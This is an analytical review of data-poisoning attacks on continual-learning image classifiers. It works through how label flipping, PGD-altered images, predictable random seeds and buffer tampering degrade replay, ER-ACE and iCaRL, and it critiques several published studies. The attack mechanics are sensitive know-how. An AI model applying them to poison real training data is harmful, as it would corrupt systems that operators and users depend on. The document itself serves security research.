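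Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, point out that an algorithm's outputs can affect its later inputs even without an attacker. A recommendation system, for instance, affects what people watch, and their choices become its next data. They also distinguish an attacker who sees only an algorithm's outputs from one who knows its internal state and random numbers. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's attacker sees the sample but cannot predict the next random draw.

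An attacker who could predict the random draws would need far fewer bad items. If the program uses an ordinary pseudo-random generator with a known seed, and the attacker can reproduce its state, the attacker can predict every storage decision. The attacker could then send 25 bad items at moments when the program will store them and not overwrite them before item 10,000. Those items would fill 25 slots, as many as 500 items sent without this knowledge.

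### Storage rules that use labels or losses

Reservoir sampling does not depend on what an item contains, which limits an attacker's influence over the selection. Other rules lack that protection. *Source code for utils.buffer* (Bonicelli, Buzzega et al., 2022), part of the continual learning library Mammoth, provides several alternatives.

One rule, called "balancoir", aims to balance the classes. It always admits an item whose class has fewer stored examples than the median class, and removes an item from the largest class to make room. Suppose ten classes have 50 slots each and an attacker sends items with an eleventh label. The rule admits the first 45, at which point the new class has reached the median. Near the 10,000th item in the stream, reservoir sampling would admit about two of those 45. An attacker who controls labels can therefore guarantee that an item enters memory by giving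 it the label of a rare class.

The code also offers class-balanced replay, which draws equally from each class. With ten classes and ten draws per step, the program replays a class's only stored example at every step. Under uniform replay from 500 slots, it would draw that example once every 50 steps on average. Class-balanced replay therefore gives someone who can change only labels some control over what the program replays.

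Another rule favours keeping items with a high loss, on the theory that the network still needs more training on them. A mislabelled image often has a high loss because its label conflicts with the rest of the data, so this rule would tend to keep it. The library also has an option for noisy labels, which favours keeping low-loss items from the current task and high-loss items from earlier tasks. A mislabelled item that the network has already memorized would have a low loss, so this option could keep it during the current task. If the network forgot the wrong label during a later task, the item's loss would rise, and the option would still favour keeping it.

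### Wrong labels in the replay loss

Once a mislabelled item is in the buffer, its effect on a single step can be much larger than that of a clean item. Suppose the network gives stored images of cats a probability of 0.9 for "cat". A correctly labelled cat then contributes a gradient of −0.1 on the cat score, since the gradient is the probability minus the target. A cat labelled "dog" contributes +0.9, nine times as much in the opposite direction. If a share s of the stored cats carry the wrong label, the average is

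0.9s − 0.1(1 − s) = s − 0.1.

With no wrong labels, this is −0.1, and training raises the cat score. With 5% wrong labels, the upward effect is half as strong. At 10%, the share in the CIFAR-10 example above, replay no longer raises the score.

Replay on these images pulls the probability of "cat" towards 1 − s, so with 10% of the labels wrong it would settle around 0.9 if nothing else changed. As long as the network cannot tell the mislabelled cats from the others, it still predicts "cat" rather than "dog" until half the labels are wrong. Random label errors therefore mostly reduce the network's confidence, although new classes can more easily displace a class it is less confident about.

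An attacker can do more damage by concentrating the errors. If one stored cat in ten is black and the attacker relabels only those as dogs, 10% of the cat labels are wrong, but they include every black cat. The network can fit all the labels by learning that black cats are dogs. Overall accuracy on cats would then fall by about ten points, with almost all the loss on black cats.

Altered images with correct labels act less directly. Their targets are right, so the damage has to come from the direction of the gradient, which an attacker can point against the old gradient, as described earlier. Replaying clean old images counteracts this, but once an altered image enters the buffer, its gradient becomes part of the replay gradient too. The attacker computed the alteration for the weights at one moment, so the image may do less harm in later replays as the weights change.

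### One wrong label in an ER-ACE batch

ER-ACE takes the set of competing classes from the labels in the incoming batch, so one wrong label can change that set for every image in the batch.

The class 3 image from the earlier example has scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for classes 1 to 4, where classes 1 and 2 are old. A clean batch contains only classes 3 and 4, so only those two compete. If the attacker labels one other item in the batch as class 1, class 1 competes too. The exponentials of the scores for classes 1, 3 and 4 are 7.39, 1 and 1, so class 1 gets a probability of 7.39/9.39, or about 0.79. The table gives the gradient on each score for the class 3 image, whose own label is correct.

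| | Class 1 (old) | Class 2 (old) | Class 3 (correct) | Class 4 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 0.61 | 0.22 | −0.92 | 0.08 |
| ER-ACE, clean batch | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| ER-ACE, one item labelled class 1 | 0.79 | 0 | −0.89 | 0.11 |

The gradient on class 1 rises from 0 to 0.79, which is worse than under experience replay. Experience replay spreads the push over both old classes, but here class 2 stays protected, so the whole push falls on class 1. With the same learning rate and feature similarity as before, this one image reduces an old image's lead for class 1 over class 3 by about 0.17, compared with 0.05 in a clean ER-ACE batch and 0.15 under experience replay.

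The mislabelled item pushes the other way, because training on its label raises the score for class 1. If all ten images in the batch have these scores, it contributes −0.21 and each of the other nine contributes 0.79, for a total of about +6.9. Experience replay with the same ten labels would give about +5.1. The clean images therefore cause most of the damage. Removing the bad item after the step would not undo it, but replaying class 1 later can repair some of it.

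One wrong label is enough to expose an old class in a batch, so a small share of wrong labels can affect many batches. If the attacker changes each label at random with probability q, the chance that a batch of ten contains at least one wrong label is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰, which is about 10% for q = 1% and 40% for q = 5%. An attacker who knows where each batch starts can affect every batch by changing one label in ten. Each additional old class takes another wrong label, so exposing many at once requires changing a large part of the batch.

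The contrast is greatest when each clean batch contains only one class, because its loss is then zero. If nine images have the label 3 and the attacker labels the tenth as class 1, the two classes compete, and the gradient on class 1 for each of the nine images rises from 0 to 0.88.

An attacker can also block learning by changing labels. In a batch with nine images of class 3 and one of class 4, relabelling the class 4 image as class 3 leaves a single class. The loss becomes zero, so the network learns nothing from the batch when it arrives. This attacks plasticity rather than stability, and the images can still contribute to learning later through the buffer.

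Whether a wrong label can expose an old class depends on the implementation. The version that Erden and Dai et al. describe has the same weakness. Some public code instead counts the classes in completed tasks and excludes all of them until the next task boundary, so a new example labelled as class 1 cannot bring that class back into the competition.

In that code, the wrong label has a different effect, because the program has replaced the score of class 1 with −1,000,000,000 but the label names class 1 as correct. The loss for that item is about a billion, or about 100 million averaged over ten items, which should be hard to miss in a training log. The gradient stays small because the replacement blocks any gradient to the original score of class 1. Classes 3 and 4 each get a gradient equal to their probability, 0.5 in the example with equal scores, so the item lowers the scores of both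 new classes. However, this safer mask requires the program to know when tasks change, which the published ER-ACE does not.

### How bad exemplars shift a class mean

iCaRL gives bad data a different route to the prediction, because it assigns each image to the class with the nearest exemplar mean. Let μ be the mean of a class's clean exemplars and v the mean of the bad ones. If a share ε of the exemplars are bad, the new mean is

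(1 − ε)μ + εv = μ + ε(v − μ).

The mean therefore moves by ε times the distance between the bad exemplars and the clean mean. Rebuffi and colleagues scale every feature vector to length 1, so that distance is at most 2 and one extreme exemplar cannot move the mean arbitrarily far.

Suppose the mean of class 1 is at 0 degrees and the mean of class 2 is at 90, with the boundary halfway, at 45. If 30% of the exemplars of class 1 lie at 90 degrees, their average is (0.7, 0.3), which points to about 23 degrees, so the boundary moves to about 57. Images of class 2 with features between 45 and 57 degrees are now classified as class 1.

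The attacker changed only the exemplars of class 1, but the errors increase on class 2. If the images of each class have a standard deviation of 20 degrees around their mean, the error on class 2 rises from 1.2% to 4.8%, while the error on class 1 falls from 1.2% to 0.2%. A test on the poisoned class alone would therefore show an improvement. Swapping 30% of the exemplars between the two classes would move the means to about 23 and 67 degrees but leave the boundary at 45, so one-sided errors harm this classifier more than equal errors in both classes.

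The share of bad exemplars can also grow without any further attack, because iCaRL shortens its lists from the end and keeps the exemplars at the front. If an attacker with access to the memory put six bad exemplars at the front of a list of 200, they would make up 3% of the list and move the boundary by less than one degree. Once the list had shrunk to 20, the same six would make up 30%, and the boundary would be at 57 degrees. A reservoir does not protect particular items in this way, because it replaces items at random.

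An attacker who can alter only incoming images would find it harder to get such exemplars to the front of the list. Herding first selects an image close to the class mean, and an image that close does not shift the mean. But an image far from the mean can do harm even if herding never selects it, because herding tries to match the mean of all the class's training images, including the corrupted ones.

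The earlier example had five images with features A = (1, 0), B = (1, 1), C = (2, 0), D = (−2, 1) and E = (−2, −2), and a mean of (0, 0). Adding one bad image, F = (6, 6), moves the mean to (1, 1), and herding now selects exemplars to match that point. As before, the example omits the scaling to length 1.

| Exemplars | Clean data | Distance from clean mean | With F added | Distance from clean mean |
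|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.00 | B | 1.41 |
| 2 | A, D | 0.71 | B, A | 1.12 |
| 3 | A, D, C | 0.47 | B, A, C | 1.37 |
| 4 | A, D, C, E | 0.35 | B, A, C, D | 0.71 |

Herding does not pick F in the first four choices, so every stored image is genuine and correctly labelled. Their average is still further from the clean mean at every length, and almost three times as far with three exemplars. Checking the memory for bad images would find nothing to remove. A random choice of exemplars that left out F would not have this problem, because it would not depend on F's effect on the mean.

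### Wrong labels on stored exemplars

Changing the label of a stored exemplar moves it from one class's list to another. In the published version of iCaRL, this affects predictions only through the class means, because the loss ignores the stored labels of old classes. If an attacker adds a cat image to a list of 20 dog images, it makes up 1/21 of the new list and moves the dog mean about 5% of the way toward the cat image. The cat list loses one image, which on average does not shift its mean but makes it slightly less reliable.

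In some implementations, wrong labels also affect training through the loss. The public library LibContinual, in *core/model/icarl.py*, applies an ordinary cross-entropy loss to the labels of all classes seen so far and adds a distillation loss for the old ones. A cat relabelled as a dog then gives the network a wrong target as well as shifting the dog mean. If the network assigns the image a probability of 0.9 for "cat", the cross-entropy gradient on the cat score is +0.9, which pushes that score down. Distillation does not oppose the first step, because its gradient starts at zero.

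The two versions could therefore give different results under the same attack. An experiment that changes stored labels needs to specify its loss, because a result for "iCaRL" may come from a cross-entropy term that the original method does not have.

### Distillation from a damaged network

Distillation can preserve damage even when every stored image and label is clean. Suppose an attack during one task leaves the network with outputs of 0.3 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog" on a stored image of a cat. At the next task boundary, these outputs become the distillation targets. If later training raised the cat output to 0.5, distillation would push it back towards 0.3.

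Plain replay would use the correct label, so with the same kind of output, the target for "cat" would be 1 and the gradient −0.7, which raises the score. A clean buffer can therefore repair a damaged network under experience replay and ER-ACE if the attack has stopped. The published iCaRL loss does not correct the network this way because it does not use the stored labels.

In dark experience replay, scores stored before an attack can help restore the old outputs, while scores stored during the attack preserve the damage. DER++ also trains on the stored labels, which gives it a second way to correct bad scores.

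iCaRL's classifier limits the effect of damaged outputs, because it uses only the features and the exemplar means. If the features still separate cats from dogs, clean exemplars give two distinct means and the prediction can be correct even when the output layer is wrong. But distillation trains the features as well as the output layer. If the attack has merged the two classes' features, the recorded outputs give the network little reason to separate them again.

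Incoming images give an attacker another route, because iCaRL also records the old network's outputs for new data. Suppose an attacker alters an image of a truck, without changing its label, so that the old network's output for "cat" rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The recorded targets are then 0.9 for "cat" and 1 for "truck". Training on these targets raises the network's output for "truck" but also preserves its false response to the alteration. Under experience replay, the target for "cat" would be 0, so training on the same image would reduce that response. The attacker needs only a good enough copy of the network to compute the alteration, not access to the memory or the labels.

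## Poisoning one class so that another cannot be learned

Most published poisoning attacks on continual learning are designed to make a model forget. In *Catastrophic Learning* (August 2026), Kluss and Bunzel instead try to stop a model from learning a new class. They call data built for this purpose a "learning blocker", and when it also makes the model forget old classes, they call the result "catastrophic learning". They test six such attacks on iCaRL, ER-ACE and a third method.

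The paper's example is a cancer-detection system that learns new types of cancer as researchers discover them. An attacker who tampers with one batch of training data might leave the system unable to learn a type that arrives later, even if every image of that later type is genuine. This is the most worrying case, but the experiments give only weak evidence for it. The damage was much larger when the attacker exchanged whole classes or altered images of the targeted class, though some of that damage would probably occur in ordinary training too.

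Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, had already measured how poisoning one task affects accuracy on later ones when Kluss and Bunzel wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied attacks on plasticity. *Attacks on Continual Semantic Segmentation by Perturbing Incremental Samples* also reports an attack that lowers accuracy on both old and new classes, in models that label every pixel of an image. Kluss and Bunzel's attacks differ mainly in choosing one particular class to block.

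### The six attacks

Each task in these experiments contains a single class. Suppose a model learns cats and then deer, their order in CIFAR-10, and the attacker wants to stop it from learning deer, the victim class. The table shows what the model trains on under each attack.

| Attack | During the cat task | During the deer task |
|---|---|---|
| Label exchange | Cat images labelled "deer" | Clean deer |
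| Image exchange | Deer images labelled "cat" | Clean deer |
| Attraction, preceding | Cat images moved towards "deer", labelled "cat" | Clean deer |
| Repulsion, preceding | Cat images moved away from "deer", labelled "cat" | Clean deer |
| Attraction, coincident | Clean cats | Deer images moved towards "cat", labelled "deer" |
| Repulsion, coincident | Clean cats | Deer images moved away from "cat", labelled "deer" |

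The two exchange attacks give the model contradictory training data, with either two kinds of image under one label or one kind of image under two labels. The other four use PGD to change images slightly and leave the labels unchanged. Attraction is meant to bring the features of the two classes so close that the network cannot separate them. Repulsion is meant to make the altered data so different that learning it would require large changes to the weights, which the method's protection against forgetting would resist.

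The exchange attacks do not require access to the model, but the attacker has to control every cat example in the stream. To exchange images, the attacker also needs deer images before the model reaches its deer task. Kluss and Bunzel imagine the attacker as a malicious employee, an intruder on the database server, or an outside company that runs the training.

The PGD attacks also require a copy of the model and knowledge of its training method. For the coincident versions, the attacker trains the copy on deer and uses it to alter the deer images. For the preceding versions, the attacker trains the copy on cats and then on deer, uses it to alter the cat images, and feeds those to the real model. The attacker therefore again needs deer images early. Kluss and Bunzel suggest that an attacker could approximate the model by extraction, which means reconstructing it from outside, but their experiments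 used a direct copy.

Kluss and Bunzel limited the total change to each image to 6, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values. If they run from 0 to 1, a change of 6 spread evenly would alter each one by about 0.11, or 28 of the 255 brightness levels. On that scale, the usual limit of 8/255 per value permits a total change of at most 1.74, less than a third as much. The paper does not state the scale. If the images were rescaled before training, as they are in many programs, the visible change would be smaller. Kluss and Bunzel describe the changes as hard for a person to notice.

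The paper's formulas also leave some doubt about how repulsion worked. To move a deer image away from "cat", PGD should raise the loss for the label "cat". The printed formula for repulsion takes steps that lower this loss, as attraction does, then selects the candidate with the highest loss. The settings table also lists a single targeted attack, the kind that moves images towards a label. Taken literally, the formula would push the image towards "cat" many times and keep the least successful attempt. This may only be an error in the write-up, but the two coincident attacks had similar results, so it is worth checking.

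### Design of the experiments

On handwritten digits, Kluss and Bunzel tested only iCaRL and the two exchange attacks, using 36 pairs of poisoned and victim digits for exchanged labels and 45 pairs for exchanged images. On CIFAR-10, they ran all six attacks on all three methods. The victim was always the next class after the poisoned or reference class, which gave eight pairs. For each combination, they averaged ten runs with the attack and ten without it. Their table of experiments gives a total of 4,480 runs, but its rows add up to 4,500, an error that does not affect the results.

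The third method Kluss and Bunzel ran is expandable-representation DER, which Yan and co-workers published in 2021. For each task it adds a new feature extractor, freezes the earlier ones and joins the features from all of them before the final layer. This does not fully protect later tasks from an earlier attack, because each new extractor also trains on stored examples from earlier tasks, which may be poisoned, and the final layer still receives features from the damaged extractor. Kluss and Bunzel describe this method and cite Yan and co-workers' paper, but they do not say which code they ran. Naming the code would have helped, because dark experience replay is also abbreviated DER.

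The one-class tasks make the results for ER-ACE hard to interpret. When each incoming batch contains a single class, the published version of ER-ACE learns from new images only through the buffer, so an attack on those images can work only that way. If classes are equally common and the buffer is a uniform sample of the stream, the newest class fills a third of the buffer after the third task but only a tenth after the tenth. ER-ACE would therefore learn later classes from a smaller share of the replayed images even without an attack.

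The paper does not specify whether its version of ER-ACE keeps future classes in the competition, which would leave a small loss on these batches. It also does not give the number of epochs or the buffer size, which greatly affected ER-ACE in Erden's experiment with single-digit blocks.

Kluss and Bunzel also always kept the classes in the same order, and acknowledge that they had no time to vary it. On CIFAR-10, cats are always the fourth class and deer the fifth. If an attack works well on this pair, the cause could be the pair's place in the sequence or the resemblance between the two animals. No reply to the paper or independent replication appears to have been published by early October 2026.

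### Exchanged labels

Exchanging labels reduced accuracy on the victim digit for every pair tested, by up to 62 percentage points. The drop did not obviously depend on how far apart the two digits were in the sequence. On CIFAR-10, expandable DER lost up to 40 points of accuracy on the victim class. ER-ACE and iCaRL also lost a lot of accuracy on every victim class but one.

This is the paper's best evidence of an effect specific to continual learning, because exchanged labels should do little harm to the victim class in ordinary training. Suppose the attacker labels every 2 as "9" and a network trains on all the digits together. The network would call twos nines, but it should still recognize real nines because every real nine is still labeled "9". Training a network jointly on the same exchanged labels would have tested this directly, but Kluss and Bunzel do not report a jointly trained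 network for any of their attacks.

How a program treats a repeated label could also explain much of the drop. When the real nines arrive, iCaRL has already learned a class called "9" from twos. If the program counts "9" as an old class, the published loss ignores the new images' labels for that class and uses the old network's outputs as targets. For example, if the old network's output for "9" is 0.1 on a real nine, training pushes the new network's output toward 0.1. If the program counts "9" as a new class, the target is 1 and the network can learn it normally.

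iCaRL's exemplars can cause a similar problem. If the exemplar list for "9" contains equal numbers of twos and nines, and their features are 90 degrees apart, the class mean lies 45 degrees from the real nines. If the mean for fours is only 30 degrees from the real nines, iCaRL would classify nines as fours. If the list contained only twos, the mean for "9" would be 90 degrees from the real nines.

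Kluss and Bunzel used Avalanche, a public continual-learning library that automatically sorts and checks the data. They report that they needed several attempts to get around these mechanisms and exchange the labels. Their result therefore depends on how the modified program handled a label that appears in two tasks, a case the published algorithms are not designed for. A learner with these checks intact might have rejected the data.

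The attack is also not subtle. On CIFAR-10 it relabels all 5,000 training images of a class, a tenth of the training set. The model never gets a correctly labelled cat image, so anyone who tested it on correctly labelled cat images after the cat task would probably notice. Kluss and Bunzel leave smaller versions of the exchange to future work.

Pawlak and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that smaller versions of the attack would be much weaker. When they blurred images in half the classes of one task, blurring 80% of the images in those classes did much less damage than blurring all of them. Blurring is a different attack from relabelling, but in both cases the remaining clean images give the network a chance to learn the class properly.

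### Exchanged images

On handwritten digits, exchanging images had its largest effect when nines replaced the zeros in the first task, and accuracy on nines later fell by 60 points. The effect was smaller when the two digits were closer together in the sequence, and Kluss and Bunzel conclude that early attacks are more likely to succeed.

Timing may well matter, but this experiment can't separate its effect from that of distance or the choice of digits. Only the digit in the first task can have a victim nine tasks later, and with a fixed order that pair is always 0 and 9. Pawlak and colleagues varied the position of the poisoned task, using a method that stores no examples, and found that poisoning the first task did by far the most harm to later learning. They consider poisoning the first task a less serious threat in practice, since the operator has the most control over that task.

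Contradictory labels would also cause a large drop without any continual learning. If half the images of nines have the label "0" and half have the label "9", no classifier can do better than guess between the two, so about half the nines would be wrong. In iCaRL, both exemplar lists would contain nines, so the two class means would almost coincide and tiny differences in the features would decide the answer. Without the attack, iCaRL's accuracy ranged from 61% to 100%. A victim digit near the top of that range would lose about 50 points from guessing alone, so other causes would account for only about ten of the 60 points.

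In a sequence, however, the network may favour whichever label came last. This fits the results for expandable DER on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on the victim class rose for the first pair and otherwise stayed about the same. ER-ACE and iCaRL lost accuracy on some victim classes. The attack did not reliably block learning in all three methods.

The attack did increase measured forgetting in all three methods, by up to about 25 points, but Kluss and Bunzel measured this on the class whose images they had replaced. In the cat and deer example, the model was never trained on real images of cats. Just after the cat task, it might still label many test images "cat" because that is its newest label. After the deer task, it might label the same images "deer". Accuracy on cats would fall, and the formula would count this as forgetting, although the model had never learned to recognize cats.

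Accuracy on birds would be more informative, because the model learned birds from clean images before the attack, but the paper does not report it for the image exchange. The 25-point increase shows that the exchange disrupted predictions for the poisoned class. It gives little evidence about whether the attack destroyed what the model had already learned.

### Altering the victim's own images

The coincident attacks had the largest effect. When PGD altered the victim's own training images, accuracy on its clean test images fell to nearly zero in all three methods, with one exception in an early task under repulsion. Expandable DER had the highest accuracy without the attack, above 80%.

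Ordinary networks can fail in the same way. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) altered every training image in CIFAR-10 with 250 steps of PGD, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, and kept the correct labels. They trained networks from scratch on all ten classes together. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 94.56% to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Random noise with the same limit reduced accuracy only to 90.52%, so the direction of the changes mattered much more than their size.

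Another group reproduced this result almost exactly. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) used the published code to generate its own altered images, and the trained network reached 8.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell from 61.8% when the attack used ten PGD steps to 11.6% when it used 100.

Fowl and colleagues report that the networks learned to classify 99.99% of the altered training images correctly, but classified only about 6% of the original versions correctly. Their explanation is that PGD adds features of the wrong class. If PGD alters an image of a dog until a network classifies it as a cat, and the label remains "dog", the next network learns that these cat-like features mean "dog". It then classifies clean images of cats as dogs. When Fowl and colleagues gave the altered images the labels that PGD had aimed for, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, which strongly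 supports this explanation.

Poisoning only some of the classes also works. In a face-recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered only the photographs of certain people, and accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%. Pawlak and colleagues blurred all the training images in two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. In joint training, accuracy on clean images of those two classes fell from 95.2% to 0.2%, while accuracy on the classes from earlier tasks rose slightly. In sequential training with a buffer of 2,000 images, accuracy on those two classes fell from 97.6% to 0.1%. The blur didn't require PGD or any knowledge of the model.

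These results make it likely that the coincident attacks are mostly ordinary poisoning of a class that happens to arrive in a sequence. One-class tasks may also help the attacker. The new images contain the PGD changes, while most stored images of old classes do not, so the network can identify the new class by the changes alone. Clean test images of that class lack these changes, so the network assigns them to other classes.

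One figure from Kluss and Bunzel does not fit this explanation. They report that PGD altered, on average, only 43% to 48% of the 5,000 images in each class, depending on the method and attack, and they present this as a sign of how inconspicuous the attacks are. But if more than half the deer images were clean, the network should still have learned deer fairly well. Fowl and colleagues tested mixtures of clean and altered images on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent.

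| Share of training images left clean | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the clean images only | 82.3 | 87.9 | 92.5 | 93.9 |
| Trained on clean and altered images | 85.3 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 93.7 |

With half the images clean, the altered ones made almost no difference. Even with 10% clean, accuracy was 85.3%. So the near-zero accuracy in Kluss and Bunzel's experiments is much worse than joint training would suggest, if their count is right. The gap might mean that continual learners are unusually fragile when a class arrives alone. The count might instead be of something else, such as the images on which PGD reached its goal, or the setup might be faulty. The simplest way to find out would be to train a network jointly on the same altered images.

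Even if the program used the correct sign, it is hard to see why repulsion would make the class harder to learn. Suppose the attacker's copy has just learned deer and gives a deer image a probability of 0.98 for "deer" and 0.02 for "cat". The gradient of the loss for the label "cat" is −0.98 on the cat score and +0.98 on the deer score. Raising this loss therefore lowers the cat score and raises the deer score, so the copy gives "deer" an even higher probability.

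Repulsion could still harm the victim's accuracy for nearly the opposite reason. An older type of poisoning, called unlearnable examples, alters images to make their loss very small, so that they have little effect on training. In Fowl and colleagues' comparison, this reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 19.85%. If repulsion works in a similar way, the altered deer images block learning because they are too easy, and the protection against forgetting plays little part.

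### Altering only the class before the victim

The preceding PGD attacks come closest to the cancer example because they alter only the class before the victim and leave the victim's own data untouched. In the eight CIFAR-10 pairs, their effect on the victim's accuracy was small and inconsistent.

| | Expandable DER | ER-ACE | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | About the same as without the attack | Slightly lower in five pairs, over 20 points higher in one | Higher in five pairs, lower in three |
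| Repulsion | Lower in four pairs, much higher in one | About the same in most pairs, much higher in one | Clearly higher in two pairs, clearly lower in one |

Under attraction, ER-ACE and iCaRL together show eight decreases and six increases, roughly what random variation would produce. Kluss and Bunzel report that repulsion reduces plasticity by up to ten points, depending on the pair. An attacker could not rely on this reduction, because some victims became easier to learn.

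Fowl and colleagues' explanation suggests why the effect is so weak. In the attraction attack, the network trains on cat images with added deer features and learns to associate those features with the label "cat". At that point, it might well classify a clean deer image as a cat. But the next task includes 5,000 clean deer images with the correct label, and training on these can overwrite the false association. Fowl and colleagues altered every image in their main experiments, so their network had no clean examples to correct it.

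The attacks harmed the class they altered. Under repulsion, its accuracy fell by up to 70 points. Yet average forgetting was negative in all three methods. Kluss and Bunzel suggest that the altered features can reduce forgetting, but poor initial learning is a simpler explanation. If accuracy on a class starts close to zero, it can hardly fall further, and a small gain during later replay is enough to make the forgetting score negative.

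This also weakens the claim that learning blockers are hard to detect while the poisoned task is being learned. A drop of up to 70 points would be obvious to anyone with clean test images of the altered class. But Pawlak and colleagues point out that operators often set aside part of the incoming data for testing. If the attacker has altered all of the incoming data, the test images are altered too, and accuracy on them can look normal.

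The paper's summary table lists stronger effects than its experiments found. It lists repulsion on the preceding class as an attack on both stability and plasticity in all three methods, although average forgetting was negative and most victim classes under ER-ACE were unaffected. It lists attraction on the preceding class as an attack on stability, but the text describes reduced forgetting. For expandable DER, the table also lists a loss of stability under the coincident attraction attack, although stability "could not be attacked" according to the text. It lists a loss of plasticity under exchanged images, but accuracy on the victim class stayed the same or rose.

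Pawlak and colleagues' experiments suggest that a buffer usually protects later classes from this kind of damage. They blurred either all or half of the classes in one task. The table shows final accuracy, in percent, on the tasks that followed. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) uses distillation but stores no examples. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that were important for old tasks.

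| | No attack | All classes blurred | Half the classes blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| LwF, CIFAR-10 | 63.9 | 65.4 | 50.2 |
| LwF, CIFAR-100 | 69.7 | 68.6 | 62.3 |
| EWC, CIFAR-10 | 24.0 | 29.5 | 24.9 |
| EWC, CIFAR-100 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| Replay with 2,000 images, CIFAR-10 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| Replay with 2,000 images, CIFAR-100 | 64.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| Joint training, CIFAR-10 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 92.7 |
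| Joint training, CIFAR-100 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 66.6 |

Accuracy on later tasks clearly fell only under LwF, and mostly when half the classes in the poisoned task were blurred. Pawlak and colleagues think the network learned to separate the classes by sharpness instead of by content, and that this shortcut made later learning harder. With replay, accuracy on later tasks was as high as without the attack. These are final accuracies, so they also reflect any later forgetting. Even so, the 13.7-point drop for LwF on CIFAR-10 shows that poisoning one task can reduce accuracy on classes that arrive later with clean data.

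The protection depends on all the stored images from earlier tasks being clean, a condition that Pawlak and colleagues call unrealistic. It holds in their experiments because they poison only one task. Kluss and Bunzel also poison only one task per run, so their learners have the same advantage. An attacker who could contaminate several tasks might do more harm to later learning, but neither paper tests this.

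When Pawlak and colleagues made LwF's distillation term ten times stronger, the relative drop on later tasks shrank from 12.6% to 7.4%, while the drop on earlier tasks grew from 3.1% to 7.1%. If Kluss and Bunzel's idea that protection against forgetting is what blocks new learning were generally true, stronger protection should have made poisoning more harmful to later tasks, not less. This result does not rule the idea out, because blurring differs from repulsion, but Kluss and Bunzel did not vary the strength of protection in any of their three methods.

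## Attacks that make the model forget old classes

Kluss and Bunzel mostly tried to block new learning, whereas earlier research concentrated on making a model forget an old task while it learns new ones normally. Most of these earlier attacks change the incoming data, and researchers tested them on learners that store no real examples. Experience replay, ER-ACE and iCaRL all store real examples, so much of that evidence applies to them only indirectly. In more recent tests on buffers, the attacker can tamper with the learner's memory.

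### Altering later tasks to erase an earlier one

In *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (2022), Li and Ditzler tried to make a network forget its first task by altering images in later tasks. Their attack keeps the labels correct, inserts no old images, and changes no pixel by more than a tenth of the brightness range.

The attacker wants the loss on the old task to be as high as possible after the victim has trained on the new data. Finding the best alteration exactly would mean simulating that training for every candidate, so Li and Ditzler use a one-step substitute. Suppose the attacker had instead inserted old images with wrong labels. Call the gradient on those images u. A training step along u teaches the network to misclassify the old task. The attack alters the new images so that their own gradient h points in nearly the same direction, by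 maximizing the cosine similarity

cos(h, u) = (h · u) / (‖h‖ ‖u‖),

which is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposed.

A wrong label on a well-learned image, like the cat labelled "dog" earlier, gives a much larger gradient than the correct label, in the opposite direction. With only two classes, the direction is exactly reversed, so for a single image, imitating the wrong-label gradient has the same aim as pointing h against the old gradient g. But g is close to zero once the network has learned the old task well, which makes it a poor target.

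Li and Ditzler attacked EWC, its variant online EWC, and synaptic intelligence (SI). These methods restrict changes to weights important for old tasks and don't use a buffer. The network learned three tasks of ten classes each: handwritten digits, items of clothing and Japanese characters. The table shows its final accuracy on the digits, in percent.

| | Clean data | 5% of later images altered | 15% altered | 10% mislabelled digits added |
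|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 66.7 | 61.2 | 53.3 | 4.8 |
| Online EWC | 69.4 | 63.0 | 55.1 | 2.6 |
| SI | 66.0 | 63.3 | 54.6 | 3.8 |

Altering 15% of the images cost between 11 and 14 points on the first task, while accuracy on the other two changed by less than two points. The attack was therefore selective, but it was also far weaker than the crude version it imitates. Adding mislabelled digits destroyed the first task almost completely. (The paper also gives results for 20% altered images, but the figures for EWC and online EWC are identical to the last digit on all three tasks, so one set is probably a copying error.)

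*PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) develops the attack further by recalculating the alterations while a copy of the network trains on them, so that they remain effective at different stages of training. The paper also tests attackers who know less about the victim, and it adds tests on deep generative replay, which replays images from a generator and stores no real ones.

Liu and Ditzler targeted the first of five tasks by poisoning the training data of only the last two. The table shows final accuracy (%) on the first task under generative replay, for an attacker with full access to the network. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photos.

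| | Clean data | PACOL, 1% | PACOL, 3% | Mislabelled old images, 1% | Mislabelled old images, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 93.3 | 87.3 | 84.7 | 49.6 | 22.4 |
| Split MNIST (digits) | 87.1 | 71.9 | 68.0 | 22.9 | 8.9 |
| Split SVHN | 71.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 35.5 | 20.1 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 76.9 | 76.3 | 76.9 | 71.9 |

On Split MNIST, 1% poison (altered images) lowered accuracy by 15 points. Neither attack had much effect on Split CIFAR-10, the hardest dataset to generate. Liu and Ditzler state that full access to the network gives the largest drop, but their results support this only for the rotated digits. On Split MNIST with 1% poison, accuracy fell to 71.2% when the attacker used a substitute network of the same design, and to 72.5% when the design was different. Keeping the network's weights secret would therefore have protected it very little.

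In the rotated-digit experiment, the six-point loss on the first task may not come entirely from the malicious gradient. Accuracy on the fifth and last task was 94.5% on clean data but about 97% in every PACOL run. The network therefore adapted more strongly to the last task in the PACOL runs, which by itself tends to increase forgetting. The altered images may have helped it learn that task, or the runs may have differed in some other way.

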